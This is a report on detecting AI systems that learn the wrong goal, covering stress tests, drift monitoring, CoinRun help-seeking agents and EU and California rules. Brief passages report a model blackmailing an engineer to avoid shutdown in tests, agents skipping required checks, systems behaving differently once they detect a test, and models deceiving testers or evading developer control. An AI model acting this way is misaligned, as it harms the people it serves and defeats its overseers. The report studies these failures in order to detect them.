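*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested language models on scenarios in which principles from a developer's written specification conflict. Five OpenAI models all violated their own specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios that produced strong disagreement between models as in other scenarios. Many of these high-disagreement scenarios exposed contradictions in the specification, and three language models that judged compliance agreed with one another only moderately. This is a serious problem for goal tests, because a tester can't identify a wrong choice if the stated goal doesn't determine the right one.

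### Brown and Young's maze experiment

The May 2026 experiment by Brown and Young comes close to a full test of learned goals, although in a very simple world. The agents moved through randomly generated mazes of 8 by 8 squares, earning 1 point for reaching a target object and losing 0.1 points for every other step. With three colours and four shapes, there were 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each, then made copies of these agents and trained them further on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave

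12 + 12 × 8 = 108

agents for the main analysis.

For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. Each pair formed a test environment, and every agent faced each pair in 100 mazes. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. The "neither" result distinguishes an agent that fails to reach either object from one that competently heads for an unintended object.

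They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, which chess players use for ratings. If two objects have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

If one object scores 400 points higher than another, an agent should choose it about ten times out of eleven. If an agent usually chose red over blue, blue over green and green over red, no set of scores could describe its choices.

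These scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest with an 89.73 percent success rate. That figure is an average over nearly 300 agents, including some trained with distracting objects, and it excludes pairs in which the agent's choices were almost evenly split. An agent's preferences can be coherent without being the intended ones. Training had not determined the right choice in these pairs, so a regulator using the method would also have to specify what the agent should prefer.

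The agents' preferences also depended on earlier training. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds after the second stage, which had rewarded neither. Brown and Young found the same persistence across their two-stage agents.

When both training stages shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it developed weaker preferences for new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red highly but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably.

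Brown and Young built a model, "latent policy gradients", that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object's total value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises its total until the agent pursues it fairly reliably. Suppose, for simplicity, that the values all start at zero and are all learned at the same rate, and that training stops when the object's total reaches 1.4.

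| Training history | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

After training on the red diamond, red and diamond are each worth 0.7. A red cross is then already worth 0.7, so the next stage adds only another 0.7, split equally between red and cross. The value of diamond stays at 0.7. In the full model, some features are learned faster than others, and training on one can change the value of another. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

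Brown and Young tested the model by fitting it to some training histories and predicting the preferences of agents with other histories. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed probabilities match. The average error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for giving every outcome the same probability and 0.092 for Elo scores fitted directly to each agent's choices. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well as the full model, at 0.155, so order seems to explain only a small part of the variation.

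A regulator could use the same tests, offering a system pairs of options and recording when it chooses neither. The results also give the regulator a reason to ask for the system's whole training history. A provider who adapts another company's model may know only the final stage of training. In Brown and Young's mazes, a tester who knew only that stage could confirm that an agent reached red crosses and never think to show it a blue diamond.

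Applying these numbers to other systems would be risky. Brown and Young studied only mazes, using one kind of network, one training method and one random seed for each agent. Their finding that shape matters more than colour fits a known tendency of image-processing networks and may not apply to other systems. Preference tests on language models have a further complication, because the way researchers ask affects the gap between the preferences a model states and those it reveals in its choices (*Mind the Gap*, 2026).

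The biggest difference from a real system is that Brown and Young knew every feature that distinguished the objects, because they had designed them. They could vary every colour and shape without having to discover which features might matter.

### Forty fixed features

Suppose a provider studies its training data and finds 40 features of the world that never varied, and assume that each has only one alternative value. The number of possible tests grows very quickly as testers change more of these features together.

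| What testers change | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 40 |
| Two features at once | 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 |
| Three features at once | 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 |
| Every combination, including no change | 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion |

Testing the single changes and pairs would take less than a second at 1,000 tests per second, while testing all the combinations would take about 35 years. Testers would also need to repeat each test with different cases, as Brown and Young did with 100 mazes for each pair.

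Changing one feature at a time is enough to reveal many wrong goals. If a system follows a caller's location, testers can see the problem by making the urgent call suburban while a central call is waiting. If they knew that only one feature on the list mattered, they could need fewer tests. They could change half the features at once, see whether the system's choice changed, and repeat the process with the half that contains the feature. Six rounds would be enough for 40 features, provided that changing 20 at once didn't make the system fail for some other reason.

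Tests that change one feature at a time can miss a wrong goal that depends on more than one feature. Suppose a different system decides whether a call needs an ambulance at all. In its training data, every real emergency came from a central landline and every other call from a suburban mobile phone. The system learned to send an ambulance if a call is central *or* comes from a landline. It still sends one when testers move an emergency to the suburbs or switch the caller to a mobile phone, but not when they do both. Goals that combine features in this way are plausible, since many of Brown and Young's agents had learned to value both the colour and the shape of an object.

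The larger difficulty is that the proxy may depend on a 41st feature that nobody listed. Testers could try all 1.1 trillion combinations of the other 40 without ever varying it. Training scores don't reveal the proxy either, so testers have to guess it, at least roughly.

Software can make the guessing easier by finding every field in the provider's records that never varied and every pair of fields that nearly always changed together. It can't find a feature that nobody recorded. Providers could also ask a language model to suggest proxies, since one did well in the experiment by Ye and colleagues.

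Random testing is a poor substitute for a good guess about which wrong goal a system may have learned. If only one case in 10,000 distinguishes that goal from the intended one, testers need about 30,000 random cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one such case, and a single wrong decision among 30,000 would look like an ordinary mistake.

### What tests can find, and what a standard would need

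Stress tests are most likely to reveal a wrong goal when it depends on one visible feature that testers can easily change. Examples include the position of a coin, the location of a caller, and the order of answers in the multiple-choice problems that Mishra and colleagues used.

Some other wrong goals take more work to find. Testers have to change the right features together to find a mixed proxy, and they need to know what earlier training rewarded to find a goal left over from it. Tests must also run long enough for a system to change its own surroundings, as the agent in Monster Gridworld did.

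Tests will probably miss a goal that depends on a feature nobody listed. They will also miss a goal that conflicts with the intended one only in situations that testers can't simulate or judge, such as when code contains faults too subtle for the available experts to find. Even a well-designed test may fail if the system detects the test and behaves differently.

A standard for finding wrong goals would therefore have to specify more than an acceptable fall in performance. It could require providers to:

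- state the intended goal precisely enough to determine the right choice when features conflict
- list the features that never or rarely varied in training, including any earlier stages, and explain how they compiled the list
- test each listed feature in cases where following it leads to the wrong choice, and test pairs of features where practical
- check separately that the system has the skills to make the right choice
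- report what the system chose as well as its score
- repeat the tests after retraining
- disclose which listed features they did not test

A provider could do much of this under the ISO/IEC draft. Testers may use "minimal pairs", two inputs that differ only in the feature under test. For a dispatch system, one input could contain an urgent central call and a minor suburban one, and the other could contain the same calls with the locations swapped. The draft also requires testers to document the system's intended conditions of use and justify their choice of test data. But a provider could meet these requirements without listing any proxies or recording which goal best explains the system's choices, and System B could pass if the provider tested only noise and bad lines.

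Some guidance already treats goals as a separate subject for testing. The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, lists separate tests for "goal alignment" and "robustness to new data". The Alan Turing Institute's *Agent Goal Misalignment Testing* covers a technique for AI agents. Neither document is a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act. The European robustness project that DIN lists is still at an early stage, so its drafters may have time to require a list of fixed features and tests that vary them.

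## Can drift monitoring after deployment detect a wrong goal?

Drift monitoring can show that the world has changed in a way that might expose a wrong goal, but it can't show that a system has one. Most drift monitors compare the data a system receives now with the data it received earlier, and those data can be the same whichever goal the system learned. Identifying the goal requires evidence about what the system did and whether that was right, which usually arrives later, sometimes only after people have been harmed.

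### What providers must monitor

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs after sale. According to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online copy of *Chapter IX*, the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Providers must base the monitoring on a written plan and include the plan in their technical documentation.

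The Act originally required the Commission to issue a template for this plan, listing its required elements, by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council dropped that requirement in July 2026, partly to let providers design monitoring that suits their organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. For now, there is no official list to guide the provider of System B, the ambulance-dispatch system that serves the most urgent central call first. The provider's plan could track call volumes and line quality without recording where the neglected callers were.

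It is not entirely clear when the monitoring duty starts. The 2026 amendments postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, while the monitoring duty (Article 72) and the duty to report serious incidents (Article 73) are in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in its *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) that the Act's general start date in August 2026 did not change. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists both duties as in force since then for products under Annex I. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, instead give December 2027 and August 2028 as the start of incident reporting, the same dates as for Article 15. The later dates seem more workable because both duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that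 classify systems as high-risk were postponed.

The exemption for systems already on the market is a bigger gap. It applies to the whole Act, so it appears to cover the monitoring duty too. If a private ambulance company buys System B before December 2027, the provider may never have to monitor it under Article 72.

### Comparing new data with old

A monitor for input drift, a change over time in the statistics of the data a system receives, needs a reference sample, a way to measure how far recent data differ from it, and a threshold for raising an alarm. The reference sample usually comes from the training data or from an early period of normal use. One common measure is the total variation distance. If P(x) is the share of the reference sample in category x and Q(x) is the share of recent data, the distance is

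d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets of data have no category in common.

The threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose a control room takes 400 calls a week and, on average, half are urgent. The weekly share of urgent calls will typically vary by about √(0.5 × 0.5/400), or 2.5 percentage points, even if nothing has changed. An alarm set at 5 points above or below the usual share would give a false alarm in about one week out of twenty. Operators monitoring 40 such features could expect two false alarms a week, and monitoring all 780 pairs of those features would produce about 39. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the operators would take longer to notice small changes.

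Monitors that check features one at a time have a worse weakness, which matters particularly for wrong goals. A simpler dispatch system than System B might decide whether each call gets an ambulance at once or waits in a queue. Half of all calls are urgent and half come from the city centre. In training, every urgent call was central and every minor call was suburban. Later, perhaps because older residents have moved to the suburbs, urgency and location become independent.

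| Type of call | Share in training | Share later |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent and central | 50% | 25% |
| Urgent and suburban | 0% | 25% |
| Minor and central | 0% | 25% |
| Minor and suburban | 50% | 25% |

Half of the calls are still urgent and half are still central, so testing each feature separately gives a distance of zero. But the two features now disagree in half of all calls, so a system that learned to send ambulances to central calls, which used to be right every time, is now right only half the time.

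A joint test, which looks at both features together, would catch the change. The distance is

½ × (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

Drift monitoring would also raise an alarm quickly, on the first morning. Each new call has a 50 percent chance of being a combination that training never contained, so the chance of ten calls in a row without one is 1 in 1,024.

But the distance would also be 0.5 for a system that follows urgency, because the calculation uses only the calls. An operator who knew only the distance would have no reason to suspect one system more than the other. Adding the system's decisions to the monitor can make the problem worse.

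| Calls that get an ambulance at once | Training, either system | Later, system follows urgency | Later, system follows location |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Central calls | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Suburban calls | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Urgent calls | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Minor calls | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The overall share of calls that get an ambulance stays the same for both systems. If the operators break the decisions down by district, the system that follows urgency appears to have drifted, because it has started sending ambulances to the suburbs, while the system with the wrong goal appears stable. An engineer who tried to correct the drift would be changing the system that has the right goal.

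Breaking the decisions down by urgency gives the right answer, but it requires someone to record how urgent each call really was, independently of the system. Operators who do this are checking outcomes rather than drift.

Input monitoring also depends on the inputs drifting. System B was already wrong in 5 percent of its decisions before the flood. If that share had stayed at 5 percent for years, recent calls would have kept matching the reference sample, and the monitor would have raised no alarm while suburban callers kept waiting.

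### CoinRun agents that could ask for help

Another approach is to monitor the system itself for signs that it is in an unfamiliar situation. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tests this in the game where researchers first demonstrated goal misgeneralization. Trinh, Khanh, Danesh and Plaut trained a "weak" agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of each level and an "expert" agent with the coin in random places. They then ran the weak agent in 1,000 levels with the coin moved. Whenever the weak agent asked for help, the expert chose its next move.

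Asking for help takes a supervisor's time, but how much depends on the job, so Trinh and colleagues did not assign that time a value. They compared how often methods reached the coin when they asked for help equally often.

Five of the methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next move. At each step the agent assigns a probability to every possible move, and one method asked for help when the highest probability fell below a set percentile of the values recorded in training. A drift monitor uses a reference sample and a threshold in the same way. All five methods did better than no help, even when the agent asked rarely, and none was significantly better than the others.

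The agent usually asked for advice too late, at the right-hand wall after it had already passed the coin, and it rarely asked on meeting a coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may in some sense register that the level has not ended as expected. A dispatch system that behaved this way would ask for advice after the ambulance had reached the wrong address.

A threshold set at the 20th percentile of the agent's confidence values in training would, by construction, lead to help requests in 20 percent of training steps. After the coin had moved, a threshold at a given percentile still made the agent ask for help in almost exactly that percentage of steps, so the agent was about as confident overall as before. The expert's moves affected which screens the agent saw, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. Still, a monitor that tracked the agent's average rate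 of low confidence would have found very little drift while the agent was running past its goal, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use a system's confidence as an alarm.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal data look like and scores new data by how unusual they are. They applied it to raw game images and, separately, to the activity in the second-to-last layer of the agent's network. On raw images, the detector worked only slightly better than the uncertainty measures, possibly because a coin takes up few pixels compared with the background. It worked clearly better on the network's activity, but the resulting requests for help had no visible connection to a coin in the middle of the level.

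Neither approach did better than asking for help at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step significantly outperformed all the uncertainty methods and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. It probably did well because it often asked early, while the expert could still steer it to the coin.

To find out whether a good method was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the changed levels themselves, which a real developer usually couldn't do. Both performed far better than the other methods. The helper that used the raw image asked for help 11.4 percent of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper that used the weak agent's internal activity asked 6.1 percent of the time with a coin visible and 13.4 percent without one. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was, and its requests didn't depend on the coin's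 position.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's internal state does not represent the coin. That may be slightly too strong, since the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained did not ignore the coin completely. But it is plausible, because in training the coin gave the agent no information that the wall didn't, so the agent would have gained little by tracking both. If the internal state does not represent the coin, an alarm that reads only that state can't respond to the coin.

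This may not be true of every system with a wrong goal. System B ranks suburban calls correctly when no central calls are waiting, so it must represent urgency in some form. An alarm based on its internal activity might therefore work better than in CoinRun. A provider would need to test the alarm before relying on it, but a provider who knew enough to run that test would already suspect that the system had a wrong goal.

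### Goals that change during use

In all these examples the goal was wrong from the start and a change in the world revealed it. A system's goal can also change during use, even if the world stays the same. This is a concern for language-model agents, because over a long series of steps an agent may accumulate instructions, notes and records of its own actions, all of which influence what it does next.

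The second problem is usually called *goal drift*, an unfortunate name because it can happen without input drift, and input drift can reveal a wrong goal that hasn't changed. The two need different checks. To check for goal drift, a provider could give the deployed system the same set of test cases every month. Different answers would mean that the system has changed, but if the answers stay the same while its results in use get worse, the world has probably changed. For an agent, the test has to include whatever it has accumulated in use, because a fresh copy of the same model might answer as it did on the first day even if the deployed agent no longer does.

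*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a way to measure goal drift in a simulated stock-buying task. The agent receives a goal from its operator and later comes under the influence of a competing one. Each available stock matches one of the two goals. In one example, the stock with ticker RUN fits the operator's goal and EOG fits the competing one. An agent that keeps its original goal should consistently buy the stocks that match it.

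The report scores two kinds of failure. Drift through action occurs when the agent buys stocks that fit the competing goal, or saves its money when the operator's goal calls for investing. Drift through inaction can occur after the operator temporarily gives the agent a different goal as a step towards the main one. The agent drifts if it fails to sell the stocks it bought for the temporary goal once that phase ends.

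The second score is the more useful idea for a regulator, because inaction is easy to overlook. Suppose a control room tells a dispatch agent to put evacuations first during a flood. When the water recedes, the agent should go back to serving the most urgent call. If it doesn't, its log shows the same kind of decision as the day before, with nothing to mark when that decision became wrong. To catch this, the provider would need to record when each temporary instruction ended and check what the agent did next.

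An agent's own notes can also cause such a change. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, agents that had written down a user's wish not to be asked for confirmation later skipped necessary checks. An input monitor trained on the old tasks might have raised an alarm because the new tasks looked different, but it would have done the same for an agent without notes, which behaved well. It would have been better to monitor the notes, since anyone could read them and see that they recorded a broader wish than the user had expressed.

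### Reviewing results

Monitoring outcomes avoids most of these problems because it compares what a system did with what it should have done. The provider doesn't have to guess the proxy or wait for the inputs to drift, but does need someone who can say what the right decision was.

Asking at random did surprisingly well in CoinRun. The nearest equivalent for a deployed system is random review, although review finds mistakes without preventing them. Suppose a doctor checks 60 of System B's decisions, chosen at random from an ordinary month. About three will be wrong, and in all three the most urgent call will have come from the suburbs. System A errs equally often in both areas, and suburban calls are the most urgent in 5 percent of cases, so three of its mistakes would all involve urgent suburban calls only once in 8,000 times (0.05³). Three mistakes are therefore enough to give the doctor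 strong reason to suspect that location is affecting System B's decisions.

Three mistakes are enough to reveal the pattern only if the reviewer looks at location. A feature present in half of all cases has a one in eight chance of appearing in all three mistakes, so a reviewer who searches 40 such features would find about five that match by chance. With ten mistakes, the chance for each feature falls to 1 in 1,024. Finding ten mistakes would mean reviewing about 200 decisions, which is still a reasonable use of a doctor's time.

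The drawback is delay. A doctor may be able to judge a call from the recording on the same day, but sometimes only a hospital diagnosis shows how urgent it was. Suppose diagnoses take two weeks to come back and the service makes 100 dispatch decisions a day. During the flood, System B is wrong in 40 percent of them, so it would make

14 × 100 × 0.4 = 560

wrong decisions before the first diagnosis from the flood arrived. For other systems the wait is longer. A bank may not know for years whether a borrower will repay, and it never finds out about the people it turned down.

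Some outcomes look good until it is too late, as in Tree Gridworld, where the agent's reward kept rising as it cut down the last trees.

Input monitoring is much more useful for triggering a review than as a test by itself. A joint monitor that included the location of the most urgent call would raise an alarm early in the flood. If a doctor then checked 50 of that day's decisions from each dispatch system, each would have about 20 mistakes. About eight of System A's mistakes would involve an urgent suburban call, in line with the share of such calls, compared with all 20 of System B's. The provider would know within a day that something was wrong and have a good idea what it was. Article 72 does not prevent providers from working this way, and the Commission could include it in the template.

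### When harm is the first sign

If monitoring fails to detect a wrong goal, the next chance to notice it is an incident report under Article 73. Providers must report any "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

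The Act doesn't define "malfunction", but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines it to include "any function of the AI system not performing as intended". This wording fits a wrong goal better than anything in Article 15, and it covers System B whether or not an unused skill counts as performance. The Commission's examples include significant drops in accuracy and, as a separate item, unexpected system behaviour.

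The guidance is not final. The Act called for it by August 2025, and the Commission released a draft that September and took comments until November, according to its announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Interoperable Europe, an EU portal for public administrations, listed incident reporting among the topics on which the Commission would develop guidance in 2026. Latvijas Banka still described the guidance as a draft after the July amendments.

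Under the draft, a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The link can be indirect. In one example, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. A suburban caller who dies while crews attend less urgent central calls is a similar case if an ambulance would probably have saved the caller.

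System B might also be reportable before anyone dies. The draft lists a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods as an infringement of fundamental rights. An ambulance system that neglects the suburbs is at least comparable. But the Commission wants to limit this category to significant, large-scale interference, so a provider could argue that one city is too small.

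artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after it or the organisation using the system becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious incidents involving critical infrastructure. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, a suspicion is enough. The provider can send an incomplete report first. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

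All these periods start when somebody becomes aware of the incident, and becoming aware may be the slowest step when the goal is wrong. Floods kill people, close roads and delay ambulances, so a control room could blame the weather for every death System B caused, particularly since the software reported no fault and its crews reached their destinations promptly. System A would probably attract suspicion sooner, because some of its decisions would look absurd to its crews.

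If System B were built on its provider's own general-purpose model, then under the 2026 amendments, the report would go to the EU's AI Office instead of the authority in the country where the caller died. The AI Office would pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, because separate device rules cover other harm. The X-ray classifier that partly learned to recognise the hospital would mostly come under those rules, which define an incident as a "malfunction or deterioration" in a device's characteristics or performance. "Malfunction" fits the classifier better than "deterioration", because it already had the flaw when it was sold.

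After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance mentions overwriting training data and modifying log files as changes that could have this effect. This rule is especially valuable for investigating wrong goals. The natural response to System B's failure is to retrain it on calls from the flood. If the provider replaced the old model and its data, nobody could check which features had always gone together in training or test what the old system would have done with an urgent call from the suburbs.

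## Do any rules treat a wrong goal as something other than a robustness failure?

Yes, the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for the most advanced general-purpose AI models lists misalignment with human intent as a source of risk, separately from unreliable performance. But the Code is voluntary, and its safety rules cover only a few developers and only large-scale risks. A wrong goal in an ordinary high-risk system still falls under Article 15 of the EU AI Act. A California law in force since January 2026 covers some of the harm a wrong goal could cause, but doesn't mention goals.

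### Article 55 mentions neither goals nor robustness

The EU AI Act regulates models as well as systems. A model is roughly the trained network, and a system is the product a company builds around it. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 55*, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online copy of the provision, defines this as a risk that is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

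Providers of these models must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including the sources of those risks
- track, document and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

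Nolte and colleagues found that Article 55 has no explicit counterpart to the robustness requirement in Article 15, so it does not expressly require a model to withstand noisy data or distribution shift. They suggest that the omission may come from complicated political negotiations, since the first draft of the Act did not cover general-purpose models. Another possible reason is that these models have no single intended purpose, which makes it harder to say what performance they should maintain.

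Article 55 might miss a wrong goal if it were only a robustness failure, but the article's duty to address sources of systemic risk is broad, and Recital 110 helps to interpret it. The recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention. It mentions model reliability separately, as one of the conditions that influence systemic risk. The recital does not define alignment, but it distinguishes alignment from reliability, which Article 15 does not do.

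### Misalignment and unreliability in the Code of Practice

Providers may use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55 until a harmonised standard exists. Those who don't use it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant chapter in full, with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. These experts assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk obligations.

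The drafters divided the sources of systemic risk into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do), and affordances and other circumstances, such as its access to tools. This division suits goal misgeneralization, because the model remains capable but tends to pursue the wrong goal. Propensities are "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns", so a company can report one without proving anything about a model's inner desires.

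| Wording in the Code | Role | What signatories must do |
|---|---|---|
| "misalignment with human intent" | Propensity that may be a source of systemic risk | Consider it when identifying systemic risks, evaluate it where relevant, and describe the model's propensities to the EU's AI Office |
| "lack of performance reliability" | Propensity that may be a source of systemic risk | The same |
| "Loss of control" | One of four systemic risks that the Code specifies | Assess it in every full risk assessment, and go ahead with the model only if the risk is acceptable |

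Misalignment and unreliability thus have separate names, but the same direct duties apply to both. However, the drafters list only misalignment as a possible cause of loss of control, which they describe as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A signatory that assesses loss of control properly must therefore consider misalignment, even if the model has shown no sign of it.

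For each systemic risk, signatories must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, evaluate the model, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. The evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and use methods that make it harder for a model to deceive its testers. Independent evaluators must normally take part. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then repeat the assessment.

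Two of the reporting duties would be particularly useful for finding a wrong goal. Signatories must give the AI Office a specification of how they intend the model to operate, including how it should prioritise different principles and instructions. An evaluator needs this to know which choice is right in a disambiguating case. After a serious incident, signatories must also provide a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs and the factors behind them. Reporting only that accuracy fell when conditions changed would probably not be enough.

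### Risk tiers based on capabilities

The Code is weaker on how companies decide whether a risk is acceptable. For loss of control, signatories must define risk tiers by what a model can do. They may also use propensities but don't have to, so two models with the same skills and different goals can end up in the same tier.

Suppose two AI agents do equally well on tests of autonomous work, but one takes an unauthorised action in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and the other in 1 of every 100. A tier based only on capabilities doesn't distinguish them. The Code also requires an estimate of probability, which should distinguish them if someone has tested for the tendency to take unauthorised actions.

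The case for capability tiers is sensible. A model that can't escape its operators' control won't do so, whatever goal it has learned, and skills are usually easier to measure than tendencies. But this reasoning offers less reassurance as models improve, because once a model can cause the harm in question, safety depends on what it tends to do and on the safeguards around it.

The Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models has a related weakness. It lets a company skip independent evaluation of a new model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than an approved one on capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and must have no *known* difference in propensities that could materially raise it. D'Amour and colleagues showed that models with nearly identical scores can behave differently under changed conditions, so a retrained model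 could have a new wrong goal that nobody knows about. Signatories must allow a safety margin for uncertainty, but a margin on benchmark scores would not reveal such a goal.

### When a company builds the model into a high-risk system

As Nolte and colleagues explain, a general-purpose model inside a high-risk system must meet both sets of requirements. Dividing the work between two companies can still leave a gap.

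Suppose an ambulance-software company builds a new version of System B on another developer's large language model. It fine-tunes the model on a city's call records, and the model learns to serve the most urgent central call first. The model's original developer has duties under Article 55, and the software company will have duties under Article 15 from December 2027. Both could work carefully without anyone classifying the preference for central calls as misalignment.

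The developer assessed the model before the fine-tuning. Under the Code, it has to consider reasonably foreseeable software and uses, but it could hardly foresee a pattern in one city's records. The software company probably has no duties under Article 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify or fine-tune a model become model providers only in exceptional cases. In its Article 15 assessment, the software company would record a loss of accuracy.

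The Code would probably not cover this failure even if the software company had signed it. A much simpler ranking program could neglect the suburbs in the same way, so the risk isn't specific to the high-impact capabilities of advanced models. The risk is also confined to one city.

A tendency that comes from the original model is different because many products could inherit it. Liang and colleagues found that agents sometimes turned a user's narrow instruction into a general habit of skipping checks. If a widely used model did this in hospitals, banks and control rooms, the harm could be widespread. Its developer might have to treat the habit as a source of systemic risk, even if each company using the model noticed only its own errors. The developer's full report goes to the AI Office, but the Code requires a public summary only where it is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks,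 so a downstream company might have to discover the habit for itself.

Supervision is simpler when one company makes both the model and the system. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the AI Office then has exclusive responsibility for overseeing the system. The Office can therefore compare the evidence about both. This arrangement has applied since August 2026. When different companies make the model and the system, a national authority may supervise the system while the AI Office holds the report on the model.

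Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a broadly marketed system counts as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, even if the provider calls it general-purpose. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A company that repurposes an ordinary chatbot for ambulance dispatch can itself become the provider of a high-risk system. The guidelines are non-binding, but they make it harder for everyone involved to deny responsibility under Article 15.

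### The International AI Safety Report's classification

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, also separates wrong goals from unreliability. It divides malfunctions into "reliability challenges" and "loss of control", and discusses goal misgeneralization under loss of control. According to the report, a model can become misaligned in two ways, either through goal misgeneralization, when it draws "incorrect general lessons from its training data", or through goal misspecification, when the stated goal itself is flawed.

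They describe little evidence for goal misgeneralization, since the coin experiment is their only example. For misspecification, they describe an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. This experiment is much closer to how people use language models than the coin experiment is.

Placing goal misgeneralization under loss of control also makes it sound more dramatic than it was in the CoinRun experiment, where the agent never resisted anyone. Bengio and colleagues explain that loss of control depends on a system's capabilities, its propensity to use them against human intentions, and its environment, including its permissions and access to resources. System B has a wrong goal and works in a critical service, but its operators can switch it off at any time, so a regulator who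 looked for wrong goals only in systems that might escape control would miss it.

Even when misalignment is classified separately from robustness failures, the two share some remedies. Bengio and colleagues mention more diverse training environments and anomaly monitoring as promising ways to address the causes of misalignment, and engineers also use both to improve robustness.

### California's law on frontier models

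California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). It covers developers of models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

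The definitions and developer duties in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as reproduced in the policy database AGORA, do not mention misalignment or unintended goals. The closest wording is in the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The definition also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In either case, the risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

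Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. These include loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

This wording concerns what a model does, so a wrong goal matters only if it leads to one of the listed results. In tests by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. If a frontier model did the same to one person in real use, the act would resemble extortion, but the harm would be far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The developer would probably have to report it only if it also involved an injury or the kind of deception the law describes.

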